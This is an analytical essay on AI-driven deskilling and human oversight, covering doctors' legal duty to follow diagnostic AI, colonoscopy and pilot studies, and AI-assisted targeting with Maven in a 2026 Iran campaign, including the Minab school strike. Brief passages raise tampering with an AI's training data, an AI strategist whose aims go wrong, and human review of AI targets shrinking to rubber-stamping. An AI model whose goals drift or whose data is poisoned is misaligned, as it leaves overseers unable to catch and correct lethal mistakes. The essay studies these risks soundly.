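Some mistakes are easy to spot. If the AI reports a tumour that is not there, the surgeon who operates will find nothing. But a missed tumour may go unnoticed for years, and some patients die of another cause first. If doctors treat a nonexistent cancer with drugs instead of surgery, the drugs will appear to have cured it.

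The problem gets worse if the AI also chooses the treatment. When it always recommends a drug for a certain cancer, hospitals collect no new evidence on whether radiation would have worked better. Froomkin and colleagues cite a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It was generally more accurate than hand-built models, but it rated patients who also had asthma as low-risk, which implied that they could be treated as outpatients. Those patients had survived because hospitals always put them straight into intensive care. People could see that the prediction was wrong only if they knew how hospitals treated these patients, because the survival figures alone gave no reason to doubt it.

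Froomkin and colleagues say that nobody could be confident that the AI's accuracy had held up or would keep improving, though they do not claim that it must fall. A critic could answer that a small decline would do little harm. If doctors are right 90 percent of the time and the AI slips from 95 percent to 93, patients are still better off with the AI. Human medicine also has questions it cannot test, since doctors cannot ethically leave patients with deadly diseases untreated for comparison. The danger is greater if the decline is large or if someone causes it on purpose. Froomkin and colleagues ask how long doctors would take to suspect that somebody had tampered with an AI's training data. That is the closest their article comes to discussing misalignment. An armed force would have the same difficulty noticing that an AI strategist's aims had gone wrong.

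### The remedy and its price

Froomkin and colleagues consider several solutions. Treating a control group without AI would give those patients worse care. Taxing AI could deprive patients of better diagnoses. The law could hold doctors liable for malpractice when they override an AI only if they were grossly negligent, but they might then override it too often.

They prefer to change the standard of care to require both the AI and meaningful review by a doctor. A patient could no longer win simply by showing that the doctor departed from the AI's diagnosis, though the doctor would still have to show that her decision was reasonable on the facts. Courts would decide case by case how much review counts as meaningful.

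If doctors have to review the AI's diagnoses, hospitals would pay for the AI without saving on doctors, and some patients might not be able to afford the resulting care. Reviewers will also harm some patients by overturning correct diagnoses. Suppose an AI reads 10,000 scans and gets 5 percent of them wrong, and that reviewers correct a fifth of its errors but also overturn 1 percent of its correct readings. They then help 100 patients and harm 95. If the AI's error rate falls to 1 percent and the reviewers' rates stay the same, they help 20 patients and harm 99.

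| AI's error rate | Errors in 10,000 scans | Errors corrected | Correct readings overturned | Net effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 100 | 95 | 5 patients better off |
| 1% | 100 | 20 | 99 | 79 patients worse off |

Review also becomes less useful for training the AI. Froomkin and colleagues point out that a doctor's decision makes useful training data only when the doctor is right and the machine is wrong, which happens less often as the machine improves. So the case for review gets weaker on both counts, unless reviewers learn to override more selectively. The remaining reason to pay for review is to have people who can tell when something has gone wrong. But review may not keep them skilled enough to do this, because checking an answer is easier than finding one. Froomkin and colleagues admit that their solution is expensive and may not be permanent, but they see no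 better one.

### Two replies

The think tank Equitable Growth (2018), commenting on a draft of the article, doubts that diagnosis poses a problem. It argues that doctors cannot be taken out of the process, because they define the diagnostic categories and judge afterwards whether a diagnosis was correct. It sees a problem only when an AI recommends treatments without being able to explain why.

Froomkin and colleagues agree that treatment is the more serious case. The reply also works for diagnosis wherever someone checks the AI's results. A pathologist who examines every tumour that a surgeon removes will find the AI's false alarms. But surgeons do not usually operate on people whose scans look clear, and in 2019 hospitals seldom kept scans together with a record of what later happened to the patient. Pathology is also one of the specialties that Froomkin and colleagues expect AI to take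 over. Still, the reply suggests a cheaper remedy than keeping every radiologist: protect the smaller number of people who establish the right answer afterwards, and make sure that they also examine patients whom the AI has cleared.

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, challenges the sequence nearer its start. Writing about English law, she argues that an AI's better average accuracy does not by itself oblige a doctor to use it or follow it. An AI that beats the average doctor may not beat this particular doctor, and it may do worse with patients who are rare in its training data. For Berz, a duty to use the AI and follow its advice depends on four conditions:

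- Regulators have approved the system, and it is suitable for the patient.
- A body such as NICE, which publishes clinical guidance in England, has endorsed it.
- Doctors can find out in advance what the system is for, what data it learned from and where it performs badly.
- The doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why it made this recommendation.

These conditions would mostly just delay the sequence. Once they hold, Berz expects doctors to use the system by default, and "mere unease or anecdotal dissatisfaction" would not excuse a refusal. She expects professional custom to replace formal endorsement over time, and writes that what is now optional may become part of ordinary competence. An AI that keeps outperforming doctors will probably win endorsement, and none of the conditions requires a hospital to keep employing people who can manage without it. Hospitals could also cut staff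 to save money before any legal duty existed.

The fourth condition could do more to stop the sequence, because doctors will never have a duty to follow the best systems if those systems stay opaque. By the same reasoning, the commander outside the town would have no duty to send in the tanks. Berz adds that blindly following an AI against the clinical evidence may itself be negligent, which gives doctors a reason to keep checking. However, developers are working on systems that provide explanations, and a doctor needs skill to tell a sound explanation from a merely plausible one. To stop the sequence, an endorsing body would have to add its own condition, for example that a hospital may rely on the system only while it keeps enough people who can diagnose without it.

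### What carries over to command

Soldiers do not normally sue their commander for malpractice, but if she overrides the AI and loses a battle, she can expect an inquiry into her decision. Like the doctor, she risks more blame for overriding the AI than for following it. Armies also promote, train and budget according to whom they need. If planning staffs mostly confirm what the AI proposes, ambitious officers will look for other posts, and after some years few senior officers will have planned an operation themselves. The army could not hire replacements from elsewhere, as a hospital that has let its radiologists go can try to do, because it has to train its own colonels, which takes about two decades.

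The biggest difference between the medical and military cases is the amount of data. A large hospital reads thousands of scans a year and eventually learns the correct diagnosis for many of them, while an army may fight only one major war in a generation. Froomkin and colleagues assume that the AI's superiority is a statistical fact, but an army would struggle to establish that, which weakens the first step of the argument. A commander could reasonably say that no duty to defer has arisen.

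But the same lack of data makes the last step worse. If an army defers anyway, perhaps because the AI did well in exercises, it will have few chances to notice a decline in the AI's performance. A new enemy weapon, like a new hospital scanner, means the AI's training no longer matches its inputs, and enemies adapt much faster than hospitals replace their equipment. Exercises would also become less useful, because many rely on experienced officers to judge whether a plan would have worked, and the army would have fewer and fewer of these officers.

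Armies can practise without AI more safely than hospitals can. A hospital that withholds a better AI so that its doctors can practise gives real patients worse care, whereas an army at peace can have its staffs plan without the AI every month and nobody dies as a result. This takes time and money, and someone has to decide how much to spend. Froomkin and colleagues had the same difficulty with a small reserve corps of radiologists who would monitor the AI and label new data. They liked the idea, but warned that there would be few if any market signals to show how large the corps should be. Proposals to keep soldiers able to decide without AI also have to settle how much to spend.

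## Doctors' skill after AI was introduced in colonoscopy

Froomkin and colleagues predicted that doctors under legal pressure to follow AI would gradually lose the skill to check it. Colonoscopy is one of the few fields where researchers have tried to measure such a loss in experienced professionals. During a colonoscopy, a specially trained doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's large bowel and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspected growths on the screen, and the endoscopist decides what to do about them.

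The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer. But nobody knows how many adenomas a doctor missed, so a change in her rate is evidence about her skill only if her patients stayed much the same.

### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. The centres used AI on randomly chosen days, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after, when the same doctors were using it on other days. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after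 AI was introduced. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, when working without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were alike, about six in every hundred had adenomas that the doctors missed but would have found a few months earlier. That is about a fifth of the patients in whom the doctors would previously have found adenomas. The detection rate fell at all four centres.

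On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, more than on days when it was off but still below the 28.4 percent they found before AI was introduced. Across all days after its introduction, with and without AI, the centres' detection rate was 24.0 percent.

That result is bad for the AI, but it also casts doubt on the explanation. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which pools 48 randomised trials, estimates that the device used in Poland raises detection by about a quarter. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the device could make up for, or something else lowered detection on all days.

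Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres gave the freed appointments to people on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried, and either could have lowered the detection rate. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel. The decline remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, which would be expected if those starting rates had been unusually high by chance.

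*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because advanced adenomas are so rare that the data would fit a fall of nearly half in how often doctors found them, or a rise of the same size.

The study lacks a comparison with similar centres that had no AI that winter. Budzyń and colleagues told their critics that the work was "hypothesis-generating", and that seems right.

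Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill, since three months is a short time to forget something learned over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when the AI was off, and cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title, suggest that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong.

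### Studies in Norway, Japan and the United States

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, this rate was 28.3 percent before AI and 27.2 percent after its removal. It fell for three of them and rose for the other three.

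This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not refute the Polish result. The estimate for the experienced doctors is imprecise enough that a fall to about 23 percent remains possible. The AI had also not improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when they were tested, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI.

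If so, one condition for a ratchet is missing, because going back would be easy. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, describes how reasonable acts of delegation can add up to a loss of skill. It presents the remedy, bringing back the practice, as simple in principle. That works for a hospital that can plan the change, but it would not help a commander whose AI fails during a battle. The Polish measurement is more relevant to her, because she needs her skills that day.

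In Japan, Okumura and colleagues' *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed doctors at one centre for three years. Half the rooms had AI, and detection in the other rooms did not decline. Doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise favourable editorial, points out that the research team included developers of the AI. A critical letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the same data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Differences between the patients could also explain the gap, even though the researchers had matched them.

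The largest study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), compared 42 randomly selected American veterans' facilities that received AI devices with 97 that had to wait for them. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent in the first group and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent in the second. The study did not test how doctors who had the devices performed without them, so it does not show whether they lost skill.

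| Study | Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Dominitz and colleagues | 269 at sites with devices | 50.7% | 54.9% (devices available) | Not measured |

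*The Norwegian rates count polyps of at least five millimetres; the others count adenomas.*

Budzyń and colleagues point out that a trial comparing days with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit if doctors get worse on the days without it. An army could make the same mistake by comparing its AI with a staff that already depends on it. The American study reduces this problem by using veterans' hospitals that were still waiting for devices as its comparison, and it still found a benefit from AI. Other trials are less favourable. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, found little gain in Taiwan where detection was already high, and heise online's *Colonoscopy study* reports a German trial in which AI did not help experienced doctors. Whether the AI's advice is better remains disputed, even with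 tens of thousands of recorded cases.

Suppose that AI raises detection by four points when it is on, as in the American study, and that relying on it lowers detection by six points when it is off, as in the Polish one. Patients then benefit overall if doctors have the AI for more than 60 percent of examinations, which a hospital can easily manage. In *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (GI & Hepatology News), Dominitz compared the devices to reversing cameras in cars. Drivers may come to depend on the cameras, but the cameras may also prevent accidents. The comparison is less comforting for an army, because an enemy will try to disable the AI when the army most needs it.

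The veterans' health system has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, which perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year. The evidence supports that decision. But with AI in every facility, the system will have no comparison group for measuring a later loss of skill unless it sets aside some examinations to be done without AI.

### Taking the help away

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of AI better than hospital records, though their tasks are simpler. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 585 people solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant. The assisted group did better at first, but after losing the AI they solved fewer problems than the people who had never had it.

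*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar gap for logic puzzles. In a final round without AI, people who had earlier asked for its help solved 3.42 items a minute, against 3.86 for those who had not. Participants chose whether to ask, so weaker players may have asked more often. The study also found that people's scores with AI overstated how well they later did alone. An army that judged its officers by their results with AI could likewise overestimate how well they would do without it.

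*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm when participants answered questions without AI straight after an AI-assisted task, and less-educated participants did slightly better for having used AI. But the questions were about the task they had just finished, so they did not show whether anyone could do a new one. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) concludes that the harm depends on how people use AI, particularly whether they let it supply the answers. Feedback on their own behaviour led participants to do this less. The study leaves open how to get people to perform better afterwards than if they had never used AI.

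The Norwegian beginners' results give some support to the hope that AI can train people. Their detection rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and was still 36.3 percent after its removal. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the gain to last, but almost none of it remained after they adjusted for differences between patients. Some of the beginners performed very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

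None of these experiments followed professionals who handed over complex judgments for years. That is the situation an army would be in.

### What is known about commanders

Nobody appears to have measured whether officers plan worse after working with AI. The nearest evidence is from a July 2025 wargame at the US Army War College, described in *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026). A team asked an AI system for a plan and adopted it. Half an hour later, the players realised that the plan required resources they did not have. One of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. It also shows automation bias rather than deskilling, since nobody tested whether the players had once been better at spotting such mistakes. The system ran on GPT-4o, and a current model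 might not have made the error, but a team that had stopped checking would not catch a subtler one.

The philosopher Karina Vold is more hopeful. She argues that AI could strengthen a commander's intuition when political leaders are deciding whether to go to war. It could narrow down the possible courses of action, draw diagrams to help the commander picture the situation, and warn her when she is too tired to think clearly. Vold does not endorse deploying such systems, and she counts loss of skill among the risks. That risk differs among her three suggestions. A warning about fatigue takes no practice away from the commander, but a ranked list of plans may, because working out which options deserve attention is a large part of what an experienced commander has learned to do.

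The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) worries about a different kind of skill. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, she argues that soldiers learn to use force ethically by repeatedly making decisions about it, much as people become honest by telling the truth. If machines make those decisions, soldiers lose the practice, which leads to what she calls moral deskilling. Keeping a human on the loop does not solve the problem, because people need experience of making similar decisions to judge the ones they supervise. After ten years of approving the AI's plans, the commander in the example of the town may no longer know when she should reject one, even if she is able to reject the tank plan.

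Vallor thinks losing moral skill would matter even if the machines made better decisions, because the skill has value in itself. That is hard to accept as a reason to let twenty people die. Her point about supervision is stronger because it concerns whether anyone could correct the AI's mistakes.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, apply the argument to decision-support systems. They draw on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and choose well, which people acquire by deliberating. They argue that a commander who repeatedly defers is also forming a habit, even when each recommendation is sound. They want officers to practise staff work both with and without AI, and do not oppose its military use.

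Neither paper includes measurements. Researchers have measured declines in people's performance on simple tasks after they lose AI help, and one disputed decline among experienced doctors. The claim that planning skill also fades is an extrapolation from those results. The claim about moral judgment goes further beyond the evidence, because moral judgment has no agreed test comparable to the detection rate in colonoscopy. Vallor herself says that whether a technology causes deskilling is an empirical question that depends on how people use it.

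The comparison with doctors may not hold, however. Endoscopists examine patients every week, whereas most officers in peacetime never command a battle, so they have little real practice to lose. Their skill comes mostly from exercises and staff college, so that is where AI could damage it. Vallor doubts that simulations can teach moral judgment, because they lack the gravity of real decisions. If she is right, many officers already lack this skill for reasons other than AI.

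Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, makes a different criticism of Vallor, arguing that technology is more likely to weaken what military institutions can do than the character of individual soldiers. On this view, testing individual officers would miss part of the problem, because an army might have many capable planners and still have no procedure for working without the AI.

### Pilots who still fly by hand

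Airline pilots have worked with reliable automation for decades, but most still fly by hand during part of every flight. Casner (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested how well this preserves their skills. Werfelman (2015) reports that 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their aircraft control and instrument scanning remained good, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

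Other studies suggest that automation weakens pilots' manual flying skills. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manually flown approach and concluded that automation erodes fine motor skills. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which pilots believed they were still highly skilled but flew every manoeuvre below the standard required for a US airline pilot's certificate. In an Australian report from 1998, 43 percent of the pilots surveyed said their manual skills had declined since they moved to more automated aircraft.

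A commander's work is closer to navigating than to steering, and thinking skills suffered most in Casner's study. Casner also cites earlier research that found such skills had deteriorated significantly after four months without flying. The researchers used that result to advise regulators on how much recent experience pilots should have. An army that wanted a similar rule for its planning staffs would need to know how quickly their skills fade. It could not find out by asking them if officers judge their own skills no more accurately than the pilots did.

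## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran campaign

The studies of doctors and pilots concern automation in peacetime. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. In the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, officers used AI to help choose thousands of targets within a few weeks. Unlike the strategist in the example of the town, the AI mostly helped to decide what to bomb rather than how to win a battle. But the officers faced a similar choice each time between acting on what the system showed them and looking further.

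### How Maven worked in the campaign

The Maven Smart System is a decision-support system built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 so that software could search drone video for things that tired analysts might miss. It now combines satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data in one program, in which officers plan strikes by clicking and dragging. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven can also suggest targets and help staff rank the ways of hitting them by fuel and munitions. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons.

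Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, runs inside Maven. Accounts of its role differ. Albergotti writes that it scans and summarises documents quickly, and thinks language models are a long way from making targeting decisions. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was more than double the tempo of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. After 38 days, US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day.

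People approved targets at several points. Albergotti's sources say that AI mostly helps with targets that appear or move during the fighting, rather than those the military chooses in advance. Military lawyers examine Central Command's list of fixed targets, which the United States has compiled over decades. In the day or two before a strike, reviewers look at each target again. If something seems odd, they can ask for a computer-vision program to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel.

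A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but people could have spent longer on each one, because many can review targets at once and analysts had studied some of the sites years before. If a proper check takes one person half an hour, a thousand targets need 500 hours of work, which 42 reviewers could do in twelve-hour shifts. There would still be a human in the loop if one reviewer spent 20 seconds on each target and approved them all in less than six hours.

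The difference depends on facts that the Pentagon has mostly not disclosed. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, gave Congress the department's fullest public account of Maven in the war in *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026). He did not say how many people reviewed targets, how long they took, how often they rejected one, or what share of the 13,000 came from the AI rather than older lists. Legislators seem to have known little more. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* quotes one member of the Armed Services Committee, Rob Wittman, who was confident that a human was in the loop. He may well be right, but we would learn more about what that human was doing from the number of overrides.

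### What the Pentagon says it gained

Stanley told a House subcommittee on 14 May that Maven and a companion data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In the same statement, he said the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. The two figures probably describe different stages of the work. Software can assemble what a database holds about a building in seconds, but confirming that the information is still correct takes longer.

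AI-assisted targeting still has real benefits. In Iraq and Afghanistan, Stanley said, analysts spent sixteen-hour days watching drone footage, and "scaling operations meant scaling people". Exhausted analysts miss things, including civilians. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued at the hearing that American service members would suffer in combat if the country lost its technological lead. If faster targeting destroyed missile launchers before they fired, it saved people, though they can't be identified.

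But the duty to defer depends on whether deferring saves lives, and Stanley's figures measure only speed and volume. They don't show whether Maven's suggestions were better than the ones analysts would have made, which a commander would need to know before trusting Maven over her staff.

AI also changes how many targeting decisions there are, which creates a problem that the example of the town does not have. Suppose that analysts working without AI would have struck 4,000 targets and made a deadly mistake about 1 percent of them, or 40, while with AI they strike 13,000 and make a deadly mistake about 0.5 percent, or 65. They are twice as reliable on each target but make 25 more deadly mistakes. Whether that is worth it depends on what the additional 9,000 strikes achieved. If they shortened the war or stopped attacks on cities, they may have saved far more people than the extra mistakes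 killed. A commander who compares the AI with her staff one target at a time doesn't have to consider this tradeoff.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported deaths range from 157 to 182. Airwars (2026), a group that researches civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded, puts the maximum death toll at 168, and includes an adjacent pharmacy in the attack. Its researchers identified 157 of the dead by name, according to the Associated Press article quoted in Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. They were 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, 26 of them school staff. KEYT reports that Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died.

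Less than two weeks later, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States at fault, citing outdated targeting data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Sources also told The Washington Post (2026) that US forces appeared to have carried out the strike, based on the initial investigation. The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but maps had marked it as a school since at least 2013. When the agency's data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to check them against newer images. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes a CNN report in which three sources said officials had bypassed repeated warnings to make this check. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that using such old data showed a failure to take all feasible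 precautions.

In a letter of 8 October published by the Office of Representative Crow (2026), members of Congress wrote that the Pentagon had neither publicly acknowledged responsibility for the school strike nor released its findings. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost at once that the school site had been hit. The independent investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. In May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). An official later said the delay arose because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

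Many people immediately suspected AI. The New York Times reported that investigators examined whether AI models or other software were to blame. But former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the error was human. In their account, the compound would have been on the list of fixed targets long before the war. Analysts either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database, and nobody noticed the new walls and separate entrance in the satellite images. Lawfare also blames the Defense Department's practices rather than the use of AI itself.

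This evidence does not establish that AI caused the strike, and more AI might have prevented the deaths. Albergotti points out that an internet search could have revealed the school. The Decoder says the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. It reports that some experts hope an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps would flag similar errors for a person to examine. Minab is a strong example for those who think that insisting on human judgment leads to more deaths, because people were in charge of the list and it was wrong for years.

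However, a cross-check helps only if its source does not contain the same mistake. Even the independently built systems that Hill and Blair want to compare would all have identified the building as part of a naval base if they had relied on the same old database entry.

Representative Sara Jacobs's remarks at the hearing in May also suggest a reply to the claim that the error was simply human. According to the transcript in Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*, she said that systems like Maven find, classify and bring up possible targets before a person makes the final choice, and so can shape who dies. She was talking about Maven in general, but her point could apply to a case like Minab. The image comparison that might have exposed the error took place only if a reviewer already suspected something. A reviewer who receives a target with its coordinates, rank and recommended weapon has to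 think to question it herself, and she has less time to do so if hundreds more are waiting.

Records of when the target entered Maven, who opened it and for how long would do much to establish whether anything like that happened at Minab. If reviewers had ample time and never looked, Minab was an ordinary intelligence failure that could have happened in 1999. If they skipped the check because the system was producing targets faster than they could examine them, the AI's speed contributed to the human error.

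Jacobs also asked which policy covers such systems. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it applies to individual weapon systems, not to software that helps choose targets. Stanley answered that robust policies on lethal force long predated AI and that the department treated AI like any other technology. Those policies make commanders responsible, but they were written for staffs that could produce far fewer targets in a day.

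### The missing civilian-protection staff

By the time of the strike, the Pentagon had lost most of the staff whose job was to prevent such mistakes. ProPublica describes a programme that began in 2022 and grew to about 200 people, some 30 of them at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Before an attack, they mapped where civilians lived and worked. They also helped update the list of forbidden targets and investigated when something went wrong. Former personnel say about 90 percent of the work has gone. At Central Command, a team of ten shrank to one, although the command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign.

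The evidence suggests that AI did not displace these people. They were fallback capacity, because they knew how to find a school without being told to look for one, but their loss does little to support the cumulative worry if AI did not cause it. The programme was collapsing by late February 2025, a year before the war, and ProPublica's sources connect its end to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's emphasis on "lethality". In the same period he fired the military's top lawyers, whom he called "roadblocks", and the administration lowered the level of authority needed to order lethal strikes. ProPublica does not report any official justifying the cuts by saying that software could do the work. The cuts look like a separate political choice, which a government without AI could also have made.

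The growth of AI targeting and the cuts to civilian-protection staff still affect each other, because an armed force that produces more targets needs more people to check them. When Jacobs asked how the department built civilian protection into its targeting tools, Stanley said that his teams considered the risk every day, but that responsibility for civilian harm lay with colleagues in the policy and personnel offices. His engineers were relying on other people to catch mistakes that could harm civilians, and the department had sharply cut the number of those people for other reasons. Air Force Times reports the cuts alongside a memo that made Maven an official programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's plans.

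Former staff think a full team might have saved the school, because it would have begun mapping civilian sites months before the attack. They have an interest in saying so, and the outdated entry went uncorrected even when the programme was at full strength, though nobody was then preparing to bomb Minab. Critics of the programme argued that the laws of war and existing targeting rules already protected civilians, and that another layer of oversight would make commanders hesitate. The first claim is harder to accept after Minab.

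### What people do when decisions arrive too fast

In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, explain why adding reviewers may not help. Their essay disputes the Pentagon's general belief that humans with AI will outperform either one alone, though it does not discuss Iran. They argue that the combination can fail even if human judgment is excellent, because fast systems leave people unable to use it.

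Sensors, drones and networks generate more decisions, and make them more complex and urgent. The people who must approve them then become a bottleneck. Officers cannot slow the system down, asking for help is useless when everyone is overloaded, and giving up goes against military culture. So they improvise, and Hill and Gerras describe three ways they do it.

An officer may bundle decisions by approving a package of sixty buildings instead of approving each one. The AI has then in effect decided what belongs in the package, and the officer could easily miss a school listed as building 43. Hill and Gerras say that such an officer is on the loop, even if everyone still describes her as in the loop.

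Human reviewers may defer too much to AI. Hill and Gerras give the example of Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One intelligence officer said that he spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human". Another said that there were always more targets, with 36,000 waiting. One person could clear that backlog in 200 hours at 20 seconds per target, but would need 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work, at ten minutes per target. These accounts by individual users show that a review can shrink to almost nothing while still being formally required, but not that American reviewers worked the same way in Iran.

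Or they may change the settings without permission. An officer could lower the priority of some decisions, extend the deadlines, ask for summaries instead of full reports, or let the AI handle more cases by itself. Each change reduces her backlog but may disrupt parts of the system that depend on those settings. Hill and Gerras warn that such fixes tend to become routine because they work in the short term, while the damage builds up unnoticed.

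Kane and Chaudhry take their title from an episode of the sitcom *I Love Lucy*. Lucy and her friend have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt, cannot keep up, and hide the unwrapped ones in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to run faster. Similarly, if officers hide that they have stopped checking targets, their superiors see targets approved on time and conclude that the system can go faster. Kane and Chaudhry cite a claim that Maven has since accelerated targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day. Spending half an hour on each would require more than 200 reviewers working twelve-hour shifts.

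Hill and Gerras conclude that human approval is a poor safeguard in such a war and that AI systems able to kill without it are "probably inevitable". They say they take no pleasure in this, but suggest that an AI designed to be sensitive to human risk might make more compassionate choices than a person advised by an AI. In research they cite, people judged job applicants as less human when told that an algorithm rather than a human analyst had selected them. If the same happens with targets, a human in the loop may bring less compassion to the decision than expected. But hiring is very different from bombing, and nobody has shown that a more compassionate AI exists.

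Critics of military AI draw a different conclusion from the same observation. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports a hearing on 16 September at which witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. This was probably the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, whose witnesses included people from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. The commission's notice warns of eroding meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions. For someone with that concern, a worthless approval is a reason to give the reviewer more time, information and power to refuse, whereas Hill and Gerras see it as a reason to doubt that the reviewer should be there.

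Much of this disagreement depends on who sets the pace. Hill and Gerras have in mind a war in which the enemy acts as fast as you do and every delay makes the next decision more out of date. That describes missile defence well, and perhaps a war between two large drone fleets, but not a strike on a fixed compound on the first morning of a campaign whose timing the attackers chose. The building in Minab would still have been there a day later. Waiting has drawbacks, since surprise matters and the defenders may disperse, but planners can weigh them against the risk of hitting a school. For fixed targets, then, the bottleneck results at least partly from a choice about how many to strike at once.

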